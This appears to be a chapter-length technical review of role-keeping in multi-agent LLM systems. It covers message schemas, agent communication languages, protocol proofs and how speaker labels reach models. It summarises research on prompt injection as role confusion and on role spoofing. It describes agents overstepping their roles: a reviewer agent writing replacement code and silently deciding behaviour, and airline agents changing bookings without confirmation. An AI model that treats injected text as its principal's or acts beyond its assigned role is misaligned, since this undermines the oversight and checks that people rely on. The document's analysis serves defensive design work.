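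Validation and constrained decoding can also produce valid messages in different proportions. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that constrained decoding changes how often the model writes one valid message rather than another. For example, a reviewer agent might choose "approve" and "revise" equally often, but add a forbidden `new_code` field nine times out of ten after "approve" and only once in ten after "revise". If a validator discards the invalid drafts and the harness reruns the model until one passes, only 10 per cent of the accepted reviews are approvals. With constrained decoding the share stays at 50 per cent, because the decoder blocks the extra field without changing the verdict already written.

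The rejected drafts also show how often the reviewer tried to send code. Constrained decoding leaves no such record unless the software logs the probabilities it masked. It does not guarantee a complete message either, because the model may reach its length limit in the middle of a string.

### What a free-text field lets through

A schema $S$ defines a set of permitted messages, $L(S)$. If its `comment` field accepts any string, then changing the comment can never make a valid message invalid:

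$$m \in L(S) \;\Rightarrow\; m[\texttt{comment} := s] \in L(S) \quad \text{for every string } s$$

An agent can therefore put anything it could write in an open chat into the `comment` field and still produce a valid message. If the programmer gives an order there, or the reviewer submits a finished function, a validator will accept it.

Constrained decoding does no better. Inside a string, where the agent writes freely, nearly every token can continue a valid message, apart from details such as an unescaped line break. So $Z_t$ is close to 1, and $q_t$ is almost the same as $p_t$. The constraint mainly affects braces and field names, where there is no room for drift.

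A schema permits drift, but agents may still drift less often with one than without one. Some schemas leave very little room for it. If a tester's schema allows only "pass" or "fail" and a number of failed tests, and bans extra fields, the tester cannot give orders or send code through its messages.

Length limits help less than one might expect. A limit of 150 characters excludes most modules, but a repaired `average` needs only 52:

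```python
def average(xs): return sum(xs)/len(xs) if xs else 0
```

An agent can get around a limit on message length by spreading a longer program over several messages. Tightening the limit also makes it harder for an honest reviewer to explain an unusual fault.

A schema can also influence the free text. The model writes a field's name before its value, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* argues that the name therefore affects the value even when the rules for the value stay the same. The paper isolates this effect by changing only the wording of a field name, not the order, number or types of the fields. A reviewer agent would probably write an explanation under `fault_description` and code under `suggested_fix`. Field order may matter too, because a comment written after the verdict has to fit that verdict. Requiring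 the agent to state its role in a field might also remind it of its job.

These influences can make drift rarer, but a message that drifts from its agent's role can still satisfy the schema. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* also warns that forcing a model to follow a format may make its answers worse, because the model has to produce text it would hardly ever write. For example, a model that would naturally reply "The answer is 14." gives an opening brace a very low probability.

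### A review with a module inside

Suppose the programmer has delivered a file, `stats.py`, whose two functions both crash on an empty list. The schema for reviews has five required fields and bans any others. The reviewer sends this:

```json
{
  "sender": "reviewer",
  "file": "stats.py",
  "verdict": "revise",
  "severity": "major",
  "comment": "Both functions crash on an empty list. Replace the whole file with:\n\ndef average(xs):\n    if not xs:\n        return None\n    return sum(xs) / len(xs)\n\ndef median(xs):\n    if not xs:\n        return None\n    s = sorted(xs)\n    m = len(s) // 2\n    return s[m] if len(s) % 2 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2"
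}
```

| Field | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `sender` | "programmer" or "reviewer" | passes |
| `file` | any string | passes |
| `verdict` | "approve" or "revise" | passes |
| `severity` | "minor" or "major" | passes |
| `comment` | any string | passes |

The harness then converts the message into prompt text for the programmer, much as Roitman's conversion function does. Each `\n` becomes a line break, so the comment now contains a complete, neatly formatted file and an instruction to use it.

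The programmer will quite likely copy the reviewer's code. If it does, the trace records the new `stats.py` as the programmer's work, with the correct speaker field, and the harness sends it back to the reviewer, which now has to judge its own code. Roitman recommends a separate critic because models are biased when they evaluate their own output. This team has lost that protection even though every message is valid.

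Whether the reviewer overstepped is still debatable and depends on how the two prompts divide the work. The reviewer left the programmer nothing to write, but it pointed out the fault and edited no files, and the programmer could have rejected its suggestion. Human reviewers also often include a few lines of replacement code, since code can identify a fault more exactly than prose.

The strongest evidence that the reviewer overstepped its role is that it chose to return `None` for an empty list without mentioning that there was a choice. The comment "decide what an empty list should return" would have left that decision to the programmer. The schema treats both comments alike because both are strings. A limit of 150 characters would block this particular module, but the reviewer could still send `average` in one review and `median` in the next.

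### Typed messages before language models

Designers of multi-agent systems met a version of this problem in the 1990s. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) labelled every message with a performative, a word for the act the sender performs. For example, "tell" marks an attempt to change the receiver's beliefs, while "achieve" marks an attempt to change its goals. According to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), the label makes the sender's intention explicit. Such labels look useful for keeping agents in their roles, since a designer could let a reporting agent send "tell" messages but not "achieve" messages.

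The labels' meaning depended on what went on inside the sender. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, tied each KQML performative to "cognitive" states of the agent. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards body, did something similar in a formal logic. According to FIPA (2002), agent $i$ may inform agent $j$ of a proposition $\varphi$ only if

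$$B_i\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \,\vee\, \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi)$$

$B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. The second part means that $i$ does not think $j$ already has a firm belief ($\mathit{Bif}_j$) or an uncertain one ($\mathit{Uif}_j$) about whether $\varphi$ is true. The intended effect is $B_j\varphi$, that $j$ comes to believe $\varphi$ too. A "request" conveys that the sender intends the receiver to perform an action. The standard assumes that agents are sincere and does not cover cases where they might not want to be.

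In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that outsiders could not test whether a program followed such rules. If an agent tells another that it is raining, an observer would have to establish whether the sender believes it. The observer could look for "raining" in an explicit list of beliefs, but most working programs keep no such list, and without one a designer can attribute any belief to the program. The assumption of sincerity also made the language a poor fit for negotiation, where agents may have reason to mislead each other. Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments that come with a role. For example, a seller might have to quote the same price to every buyer within a certain period, and an observer could check this from the seller's messages alone.

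Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, also wanted rules that let an independent observer determine whether agents were following them. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) called checking a message's syntax trivial but checking its meaning hard, because nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs and intentions FIPA used to a program.

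The 1999 paper replaced belief with knowledge defined by the program's state. A program knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation where the program would have the same internal state. An agent that sends "inform" must know the message's content in this sense, and a verifier can try to prove from the program that it does. This approach suits small programs with well-defined variables but would be far harder to apply to a language model, which works from a long text and sends claims in ordinary English.

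The current schema in Roitman takes its message types from FIPA and explains them in the same terms. "Inform" means that the sender believes the content, and "request" means that it wants the receiver to do something. The code checks only that the label is one of the eight on the list, so the old objection still applies. The new schema checks even less in one respect, because Roitman's content is natural language, whereas FIPA's examples use formal languages such as Prolog, which a program can parse. The `sender` field is a plain string, so a reviewer could sign a message as the programmer unless the harness fills in the name.

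A message's label may also not match its text. If only the reviewer may send a "request", the programmer can phrase an order as a report and send it as an "inform": "The reviewer still has to write the empty-list check." Singh had already complained that KQML agents tended to replace all their message types with variants of "tell".

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents playing the game Among Us. It sorts their free-form messages into categories such as assertions, promises and directives, without relying on how the sender labels them. The same method could measure role-keeping by counting the orders given by an agent whose role is only to report, although that was not the study's aim.

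### What protocol proofs cover

An outside observer can see the order of messages but not an agent's beliefs. Labrou and Finin wrote a grammar for how KQML messages may combine into conversations, and programming-language researchers have developed the idea much further. Session types describe the order and types of messages in an exchange. Choreographies describe the whole exchange in one program, from which software derives a separate program for each participant. Several projects in 2026 applied these ideas to AI agents.

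Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Strabo*, examined the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping agents. Its definition consists of JSON schemas, prose and example messages. They rewrote the checkout as a formal protocol that also assigns each field to a role. The customer's side sets the list of items and the buyer, while the merchant sets the totals and the order details. A software layer rejects a value from a role that doesn't own the field.

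This closes a gap, since a schema that requires `totals` to have the right type does not prevent the customer from filling it in. In a software team, the same mechanism could let only the reviewer set `verdict` and only the programmer set `code`. The reviewer would still control `comment` and could write anything in it. Christie and colleagues showed that their agents could work with Google's sample agents, but this tested compatibility, not whether agents stay in their roles. They mention a language model only as a possible operator of such an agent.

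Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, prove more about the exchange as a whole. With their system, ZipperGen, a designer writes one workflow that sets out who acts, who sends what to whom, and who decides at each branch. ZipperGen derives a program for each agent and adds control messages, so that the others learn which branch the deciding agent has chosen. Using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, Bollig and colleagues established two properties:

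- The agents' completed runs match the designer's workflow, once the extra control messages are taken out.
- No run gets stuck in a deadlock, where agents wait for messages that never come. Every partial run can continue to a complete one.

The proofs treat a call to a language model as an opaque function that returns values of the right type. They don't cover the quality of those values, or calls that never return. In one example, a planner writes a plan, a human reviewer criticises it, and an executor carries out the plan without waiting for the criticism. The guarantees would still hold if the reviewer sent back a new plan instead of criticism, because `critique` only has to be a string.

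A small test in the same paper shows that a workflow can have the correct structure and still give a wrong result. A model had to write a workflow that divided a calculation among three calculator agents. GPT-4.1's workflows passed every check at the first attempt in all 10 runs, but only 6 gave the right answer. The other four applied the rule for division by zero to part of the expression instead of the whole. The test measured task success, so it has no bearing on whether the agents kept to their roles.

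*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces a protocol on a single agent as it runs. The designer specifies which tools are legal in each state, and on every turn the software offers the model only those tools. The software also checks the protocol in advance for dead ends. Sikaroudi tested this with an airline agent that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers pressured the agent by refusing to confirm the first time and telling it to "just do it".

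The standard agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made none. The design guaranteed this result, because the software and the metric used the same test for a "yes". That test would also have accepted "yes, but not that one". The two agents' success rates did not differ significantly.

These figures measure whether agents followed a rule about the order of actions. This is closer to role-keeping than task success is, although there was no second agent whose role the first could take. The figures also show that task success is a poor measure of such failures. For example, in the first run under pressure with Haiku, the standard agent broke the rule in 13 tasks but still received full marks on 8 of them.

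A protocol like this could allow a reviewer to call only one tool, `submit_review`, but the reviewer could still write a whole code module in that tool's text argument. Sikaroudi suggests that constrained decoding could extend enforcement to the content of each turn, which Concordat does not yet attempt.

Some protocols do constrain the content of messages. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) adds conditions on values to session types for messages between a drone and its ground station. For example, when the station announces the number of items in a mission, the number must be at least 1 and below a fixed limit. A review protocol could similarly require that a line number exists in the file, or that a "revise" verdict comes with at least one fault. To ban implementation from a comment in the same way, a designer would need a computable test that separates explanation from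 implementation. The review of `stats.py` shows that this distinction is hard to make even for a human reader.

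## How speaker labels reach a model and how far it relies on them

A message schema can guarantee that every message has a `sender` field, but this helps the receiving agent only if the sender's name reaches the model and the model uses it. Speaker labels are a handful of tokens among thousands in the model's input. The standard labels distinguish only a few kinds of speaker, which do not include "reviewer" or "programmer".

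### From a message to tokens

Suppose the programmer has repaired `average` and the reviewer must check it again. The framework stores the programmer's message as an object with a sender, a receiver and some text. Before calling the reviewer's model, the harness converts this message and the rest of the history into a list of entries, each with a role and content. A chat template then joins the list into the single sequence that the model reads. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the extra tokens the template adds show the model the structure of the chat.

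Many models use templates of the kind that Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, describe. The same two markers open and close every message, and the role comes right after the opening marker:

| Role | Usual source of the text | Tokens in front of the text |
|---|---|---|
| system | the designer's standing instructions | opening marker, "system" |
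| user | the person the model is answering | opening marker, "user" |
| assistant | the model itself | opening marker, "assistant" |
| tool | the output of a tool | opening marker, "tool" |

The markers are special tokens, which only the template can produce. If the same characters occur inside a message, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens. The role word after the marker is an ordinary token in these templates, but some models have a special token for each role. Hugging Face compares two models built on the same base model, Zephyr-7B, which has separate tokens for user and assistant messages, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has tokens only for the start and end of each user message.

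The template usually ends by opening a new assistant message, which the model then writes. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Every agent's call, including the programmer's and the reviewer's, therefore ends with an opening for the "assistant", so the label means little more than "the speaker whose turn it is". A message that the programmer wrote as the assistant needs a different label before the reviewer reads it.

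### A third agent has no label of its own

OpenAI designed its models to play only one participant in a conversation, according to DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of the rules for model behaviour that OpenAI published in May 2024. Two agents can still converse under this design, because each is the assistant in its own calls and its partner is the user. CAMEL's prompts, which use "you" and "I", fit this arrangement.

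The trouble starts with a third agent. Suppose an architect has joined the team, and the reviewer is about to speak for the second time. Its history contains three messages, which the harness could present in any of these ways:

| Writer and text | Others as "user" | Everyone as "assistant" | Names in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect: an empty list should return `None` | user | assistant | user, starting with "Architect:" |
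| Reviewer: the function crashes on an empty list | assistant | assistant | assistant |
| Programmer: fixed, please check it again | user | assistant | user, starting with "Programmer:" |

If the other agents' messages are all labeled "user", the reviewer can't tell from the labels that the architect and the programmer are different agents, or that neither is a human. The user label also carries authority. OpenAI's rules, as quoted in the forum thread *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?*, give user messages a place in the chain of command but give none to assistant and tool messages. If the programmer writes "add the check yourself", the request reaches the reviewer with the authority of a user's instruction. A model that follows the rules has some reason to comply, and if it does, the two agents have flipped roles.

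When every agent's messages are labeled "assistant", the reviewer's model receives the programmer's "fixed" as its own earlier message. This can also happen by accident if a harness hands a conversation to a new agent without changing the labels. The previous agent's messages are then still attributed to the assistant, although the new system prompt describes a different agent. Using one label for every agent can also cause a technical problem, because most models don't support several assistant messages in a row, according to Hugging Face.

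Speaker names written into the message text work with any model and any number of agents. A harness can even put the whole transcript into one user message, with a name before each contribution. But the model then has to infer from ordinary text that "Programmer:" begins a new contribution, and it may get this wrong if the architect's message quotes an older exchange that also contains names.

If the model's template supports tool results, a designer could also return another agent's message as one. This suits a message that the reviewer should treat as information, not as instructions.

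### Names that may never arrive

Some interfaces have fields that identify the speaker. In OpenAI's chat interface, a user message can have a `name` alongside its role and content. In OpenAI's newer service for managed agents, a message to a subagent (an agent that works for another agent) records the IDs of the sender and recipient. These fields seem to provide the label that a third agent otherwise lacks.

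However, a name reaches the model only if software writes it into the token sequence. Hugging Face describes the template input as messages that each have a role and content. If a framework adds a `name` and the template has no place for it, the name is left out of the model's input.

Even a message's role can get lost in a model's chat template. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that the template of Gemma-3, an open model from Google, has only two roles, "user" and "model". It turns system messages into user messages and drops tool messages. A reviewer running on Gemma-3 with this template would never receive a report that its framework sent as a tool result.

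With an open model, a designer can have Hugging Face's library return the finished prompt and check whether it contains the name. Many closed models don't allow this check because their interfaces don't expose the final token sequence. Designers therefore can't safely assume that a name field reaches every model, and should also write the name into the message content when the model needs it. The IDs are still useful in the trace, where a checker can read them even if the model never received them.

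Harmony, the format of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, adds two more labels, a channel and a recipient. OpenAI explains that the channel separates the model's reasoning from its final answer and from remarks before a tool call. The recipient is where the message should go, such as a particular tool. Neither label identifies which of several agents wrote the message.

However, channels affect the history. According to the *harmony utils* documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models, the software should remove a Harmony model's earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. A reviewer agent would then keep its previous verdict but lose the reasoning behind it, including any reminder of its role.

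The published format does not always match what the model reads. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of the larger gpt-oss model lists differences between the model's chat template and OpenAI's guide to the Harmony format, mostly in how the template handles tool calls.

### Reading the speaker from inside a model

Three research teams measured in 2026 how far models rely on the speaker labels that reach them. Their results seem to conflict at first. All three tested the roles in chat templates, such as user and tool, but none tested job roles such as reviewer or counted role drift. Two teams were mainly concerned with security, because outsiders can hijack an agent if it mistakes their text for its user's.

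In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wanted to know which role a model's hidden states represent. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. A classifier trained on real conversations could not answer this, because users and assistants also write differently, and the classifier might learn to recognise their style and ignore the role labels.

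So Ye and colleagues removed the difference in style. They took 250 passages of ordinary text from the data that developers use to train language models, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in five different role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (A role tag here is everything the template needs to open and close a message in that role.) This produced about 1,250 sequences per model. They then recorded the hidden states of the passages, leaving out those of the tags, and trained a linear probe for each layer. If $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$, the probe computes the probability of role $r$ as

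$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. All five versions of a passage have the same words, so the probe can tell them apart only by how the tags change those words' hidden states. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it both recognised the tags on new passages and identified the roles in real conversations.

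They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, and then where and when to plant them in Austin. They tested the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside one user message. The table shows the average probability that the middle-layer probe assigned to each text's original role.

| Original role | Correct tags | No tags | All inside a user message |
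|---|---|---|---|
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The tags made almost no difference. When the whole conversation was placed inside a user message, the probe's score for the user role was only 2 per cent on the model's reasoning and 1 per cent on its answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style outweighs the tag when they conflict.

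One conversation is thin evidence, so they repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. They kept the human messages, had each model write its own replies, and put everything inside a tool message. The probability of the user role for text by users fell, but not by much:

| Model | User text in user tags | User text in tool tags | Assistant text in assistant tags | Assistant text in tool tags |
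|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The first two percentage columns show the probability of the user role, and the last two show that of the assistant role. The wrong tag lowered these probabilities in every model, by between 2 and 12 points.

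For the system role, position mattered more than the tag. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from other conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a properly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe assigned this prompt only about a 5 per cent probability of being in the system role, compared with close to 100 per cent for untagged text at the very start. Even when the system prompt was in its usual place at the start, the probability fell quickly as the prompt went on. Agents' role descriptions are usually in the system prompt, so if the pattern holds for other models, the last lines of a long description may register less as system instructions than the first.

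Ye and colleagues also tested whether this measure was connected to behaviour. In 160 prompts where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, they used the ratio of system to user probability to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. The prediction scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens. Following the system prompt over the user is closer to keeping to a job role than the tomato conversation is, though it is still not the same thing.

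The probes divide 100 per cent among the available roles, so they can't show that a text both sounds like reasoning and has a user tag. The model might also store the tag in a part of its hidden states that the probes don't measure. The results therefore show which signal dominates in the representation that the probes found, but not that the tag is gone from the model.

### Content and structure

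Edelman and colleagues tested attribution, meaning whether a model can tell who said what, by asking models directly. They gave each model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred together only once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. The test doesn't measure task success or whether agents keep to their roles.

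A model could infer who wrote a message from its content, since a short request is probably from a user and a block of JSON is probably from a tool. It could also use structure, by looking for the nearest sign that a new message begins. The only fully reliable structural method is to find the last special token that opens a message and read the role word after it.

To make the content method precise, let $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ be the frequencies of token $x$ in user and tool messages. The evidence from one token is

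$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

If "please" were four times as common in user messages as in tool messages, it would add $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ to the evidence that a message came from a user. A brace that was 20 times as common in tool messages would subtract 3.0. A model that averages these values over nearby tokens can identify the source of most ordinary messages without using their labels.

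The three methods give different answers only in unusual conversations:

| Method | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Misleading structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by content | right | wrong | right |
| Go by anything that looks like a message boundary | right | right | wrong |
| Go by special tokens only | right | right | right |

Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can carry out the reliable method with just two layers. But ordinary training data doesn't favour this method over the other two, because all three work on it.

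To separate reliance on content from reliance on structure, Edelman and colleagues built two kinds of test. In one, they put several consecutive messages into a single message, so that some of the text looked as if it came from a different role. In the other, every message held random text from the internet, so the content gave no clue to the role, and the structure was misleading. Models differed a good deal. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading structure did, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes about content than about structure. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models mix methods than of how any one model mixes them.

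Training can change the mixture. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one on examples with misleading content and one on examples with misleading structure. They tested both on examples that neither had seen:

| Share of correct answers | Original model | Trained on content | Trained on structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
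| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Misleading structure, the model's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Misleading structure, other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle little beyond the problem it was trained on. A small two-layer model trained from scratch showed a similar shift. It relied on content at first, but after training on misleading content it relied on structure, even when the structure was misleading. So a model that passes one test of attribution may still be using an unreliable method.

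Their remedy uses a probe to read which role the model has inferred for each message and compares it with the true role, which the harness always knows. It doesn't change how the model infers roles. Like Ye and colleagues, they trained linear probes, but on entire made-up conversations instead of single messages. Each turn consisted of random tokens, so the probes could not learn anything from style. In tests on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes could catch more than 99 per cent of the messages that had misled the model without flagging any ordinary ones.

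Edelman and colleagues also built more than 100 probes for each model using Ye and colleagues' method, and the best of these did clearly worse. They call the earlier version "an inconsistent interpretability tool". This is a reason for caution about the exact percentages in the tomato conversation, but less of a reason to doubt the main finding, because Edelman and colleagues' own question-and-answer tests also show models going by content when the labels conflict with it.

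### The same claim under different labels

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest the opposite. A known weakness of models is that they often fail to point out mistakes in their own reasoning that they would notice in somebody else's. Chen and colleagues suspected that the speaker label contributes a lot to this failure.

The researchers planted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's reasoning and kept the tasks where the model did not correct it unprompted. In the baseline, they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they first repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, as the output of a calculator tool, or as a system message inside tags with the word "memory". Qwen2.5-72B, also one of the tested models, judged whether each answer explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that did, for half of the 12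 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User | Tool | System, "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
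| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one new label produced a statistically significant increase. One of the two exceptions was gpt-oss-20b, whose high baseline left little room for improvement.

The claim appears once in the baseline but twice in the other conditions, so repetition might explain the gain. Chen and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic tasks with Qwen2.5-72B by putting both copies in the model's own reasoning. The rate rose only from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the "memory" message.

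But that message differs from the model's reasoning in both its role and the word "memory". Another of their tests separates the two. A system message with a nonsense word in the tags instead of "memory" reached only 30 per cent, while plain square brackets around the claim, with no role label, reached 33.3 per cent. For this model and task, then, the system role added nothing by itself, and most of the gain came from the word.

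The comparison between user and tool messages is better evidence of the role labels' effect, because both contain the second copy in the same position, without the word "memory". Llama-3.3-70B identified the false arithmetic claim in 60 per cent of cases when it came from a user and in 3.3 per cent when it came from a tool. The tool message also carried the name "calculator", which may have led the model to trust it. That explanation is less convincing for the ordering puzzles, where a calculator has no special authority and the gap was just as wide. Qwen2.5-72B treated the two labels alike in arithmetic, so the effect depends on the model.

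Gemma-3's template provides an accidental check. It dropped the tool message, and the result matched the 30 per cent baseline exactly. It also turned the system message into a user message, and the system and user conditions both scored 96.7 per cent.

These percentages measure whether a model points out an error, which is a large part of a reviewer's job, but not whether it stays in its role. The labels also barely changed task success. On the arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B already reached the right answer in 70 and 77 per cent of baseline runs, respectively, because they often recalculated without mentioning the mistake, and no label changed these rates significantly.

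Chen and colleagues also wrote a false claim into arithmetic tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly. The model adopted the claim in its final answer in about 83 per cent of cases when the claim was labelled as the model's own reasoning, and in at most 3.3 per cent under any outside label. A harness would mislabel a programmer's message in the same way if it passed the message to the reviewer as the assistant's words.

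### From chat roles to job roles

These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a speaker label probably matters most when the text doesn't reveal its source. Anyone could have written "5 × 16 = 96", so its wording gives a model few clues and the label can have more influence. The tomato conversation contains many clues, including phrases like "The user wants" that are typical of a model's reasoning, and there the style outweighed the tag. The probes of Ye and colleagues support this reading, because they could identify the tag on ordinary web text, where style gave no hint. It remains a guess, because the teams used mostly different models and measured different things: hidden states, answers about who spoke, and corrections of errors.

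Models get extensive training in telling user, assistant and tool messages apart, and the template marks each type with dedicated tokens. In a team of agents, only ordinary words, in the system prompt or in front of a message, distinguish a reviewer from a programmer. Models are unlikely to track these job names more reliably than the labels built into the format, but none of the three studies tested this.

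When a framework presents other agents as "user", the reviewer's model may still represent its partner's messages much like its own. The agents in a team often run on the same model, so the programmer's messages are in the style that the reviewer's model associates with the assistant. In tests by Ye and colleagues, text in that style kept at least 85 per cent of its assistant probability under a tool tag, and 92 per cent in the tomato conversation under a user tag. This could contribute to echoing, although nobody in these studies looked for it. The label may nevertheless affect what the reviewer does, since Chen and colleagues found that models criticised a claim more readily when it came from a user.

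The second inference is that speaker labels would matter most when an agent oversteps its role, because the content of its message then suggests a different speaker. If a model judges by content who is speaking, it will usually be right when agents keep to their jobs, since the programmer sends code and the reviewer sends criticism. It is most likely to be wrong when the reviewer sends a finished function, because the message looks like the programmer's work, and later agents may treat it as such even though its label is correct.

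An experiment could test both ideas by running the same team on the same tasks with each of the three renderings and having a judge who can't see the labels count the drift. Until someone does this, a reviewer is probably safest receiving other agents' work under an outside label, with the writer's name in the text. Presenting that work as the assistant's own looks like the worst option, because models in Chen and colleagues' tests were least likely to challenge false claims under the assistant label.

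## Requiring agents to state their role in every message

An agent can also write its own speaker label. In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce required agents to state their role in a field at the start of every message, and counted how often they echoed their partners. It is the most direct test so far of whether a message schema reduces role drift. With the field, agents echoed in about 9 per cent of conversations. Comparing this with the study's best-known figure for conversations without the field, 70 per cent, greatly overstates the reduction, because the models with the highest rates never used the schema.

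### Buyers and sellers with private instructions

Each conversation has two agents. In three settings, a customer and a seller negotiate over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. The fourth pairs a patient with a doctor. Every agent has its own identity, objectives, tools and utility (a rule for scoring the outcome). In the hotel prompts, the customer has a budget of $150 a night, and gains a point for each dollar the price is under budget or loses a point for each dollar over. The hotel's agent gets 10 points for a completed booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit.

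The harness passes only the text of messages between the agents, so neither sees the other's instructions, tools or reasoning. Before replying, an agent can make up to ten model calls, for instance to look up room prices. The conversation ends when the agents complete a transaction or when each has had 12 turns.

The 66 configurations pair 22 customer agents with three seller agents. The customers ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some at several reasoning settings, and the sellers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried three wordings of the identity prompt and collected over 2,500 conversations. That is about 38 per configuration, but only about four for each combination of configuration, commercial setting and prompt, so the broad averages are more reliable than the narrow ones.

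GPT-4o judged every conversation that ended in a completed transaction. Its instructions for the hotel setting describe how a customer should sound and list warning signs, such as a customer saying "We look forward to welcoming you". Shekkizhar and colleagues reviewed a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative cases and report 91.1 per cent agreement with its judgements. They give the sample size as 150, but no whole number out of 150 makes 91.1 per cent, while 82 out of 90 does.

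### Echoing without the schema

How often a customer agent echoed depended heavily on its model and, for some models, on the setting. These are the lowest and highest rates across the three commercial settings:

| Customer's model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 10% |

Average echoing rates for each model range from about 5 to 70 per cent. Larger models did not always echo less. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 echoed in 11.5 and 9.1 per cent of conversations, less than many larger commercial models.

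Reasoning made little difference to echoing. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations and non-reasoning models in 37.7 per cent, and results for the low, medium and high reasoning settings were within 0.2 points of each other. In the reasoning traces that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, the models rarely restated their role. One customer agent planned to report details "back to the user", as if it were serving someone instead of bargaining with a seller. Chat templates may encourage this, since they usually present an agent's partner as the user.

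Stronger identity prompts reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. The strongest included a statement that the hotel customer was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. But the rest of the prompt stayed the same, and some of it would suit a seller. It gave the customer "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", included instructions to increase the value of the booking and mentioned a commission. Even "customer agent" could mean someone who serves customers. Models such as GPT-5 handled this wording, but a clearer prompt might have reduced echoing in the others more than the three variants did.

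Customers echoed more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models to serve customers and seldom to act as customers. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, found some support for this inside a model. They had it describe the same dialogues from the user's and the assistant's point of view, and took the difference between the average hidden states as a "user" direction. When they pushed the hidden states of Qwen 3.5 9B along this direction, its requests became shorter and more casual, and their score for resemblance to real users rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. Activity along the direction weakened as simulated conversations went on. A customer agent might therefore start behaving like an assistant again even without copying its partner, although Jeong and colleagues did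 not measure echoing.

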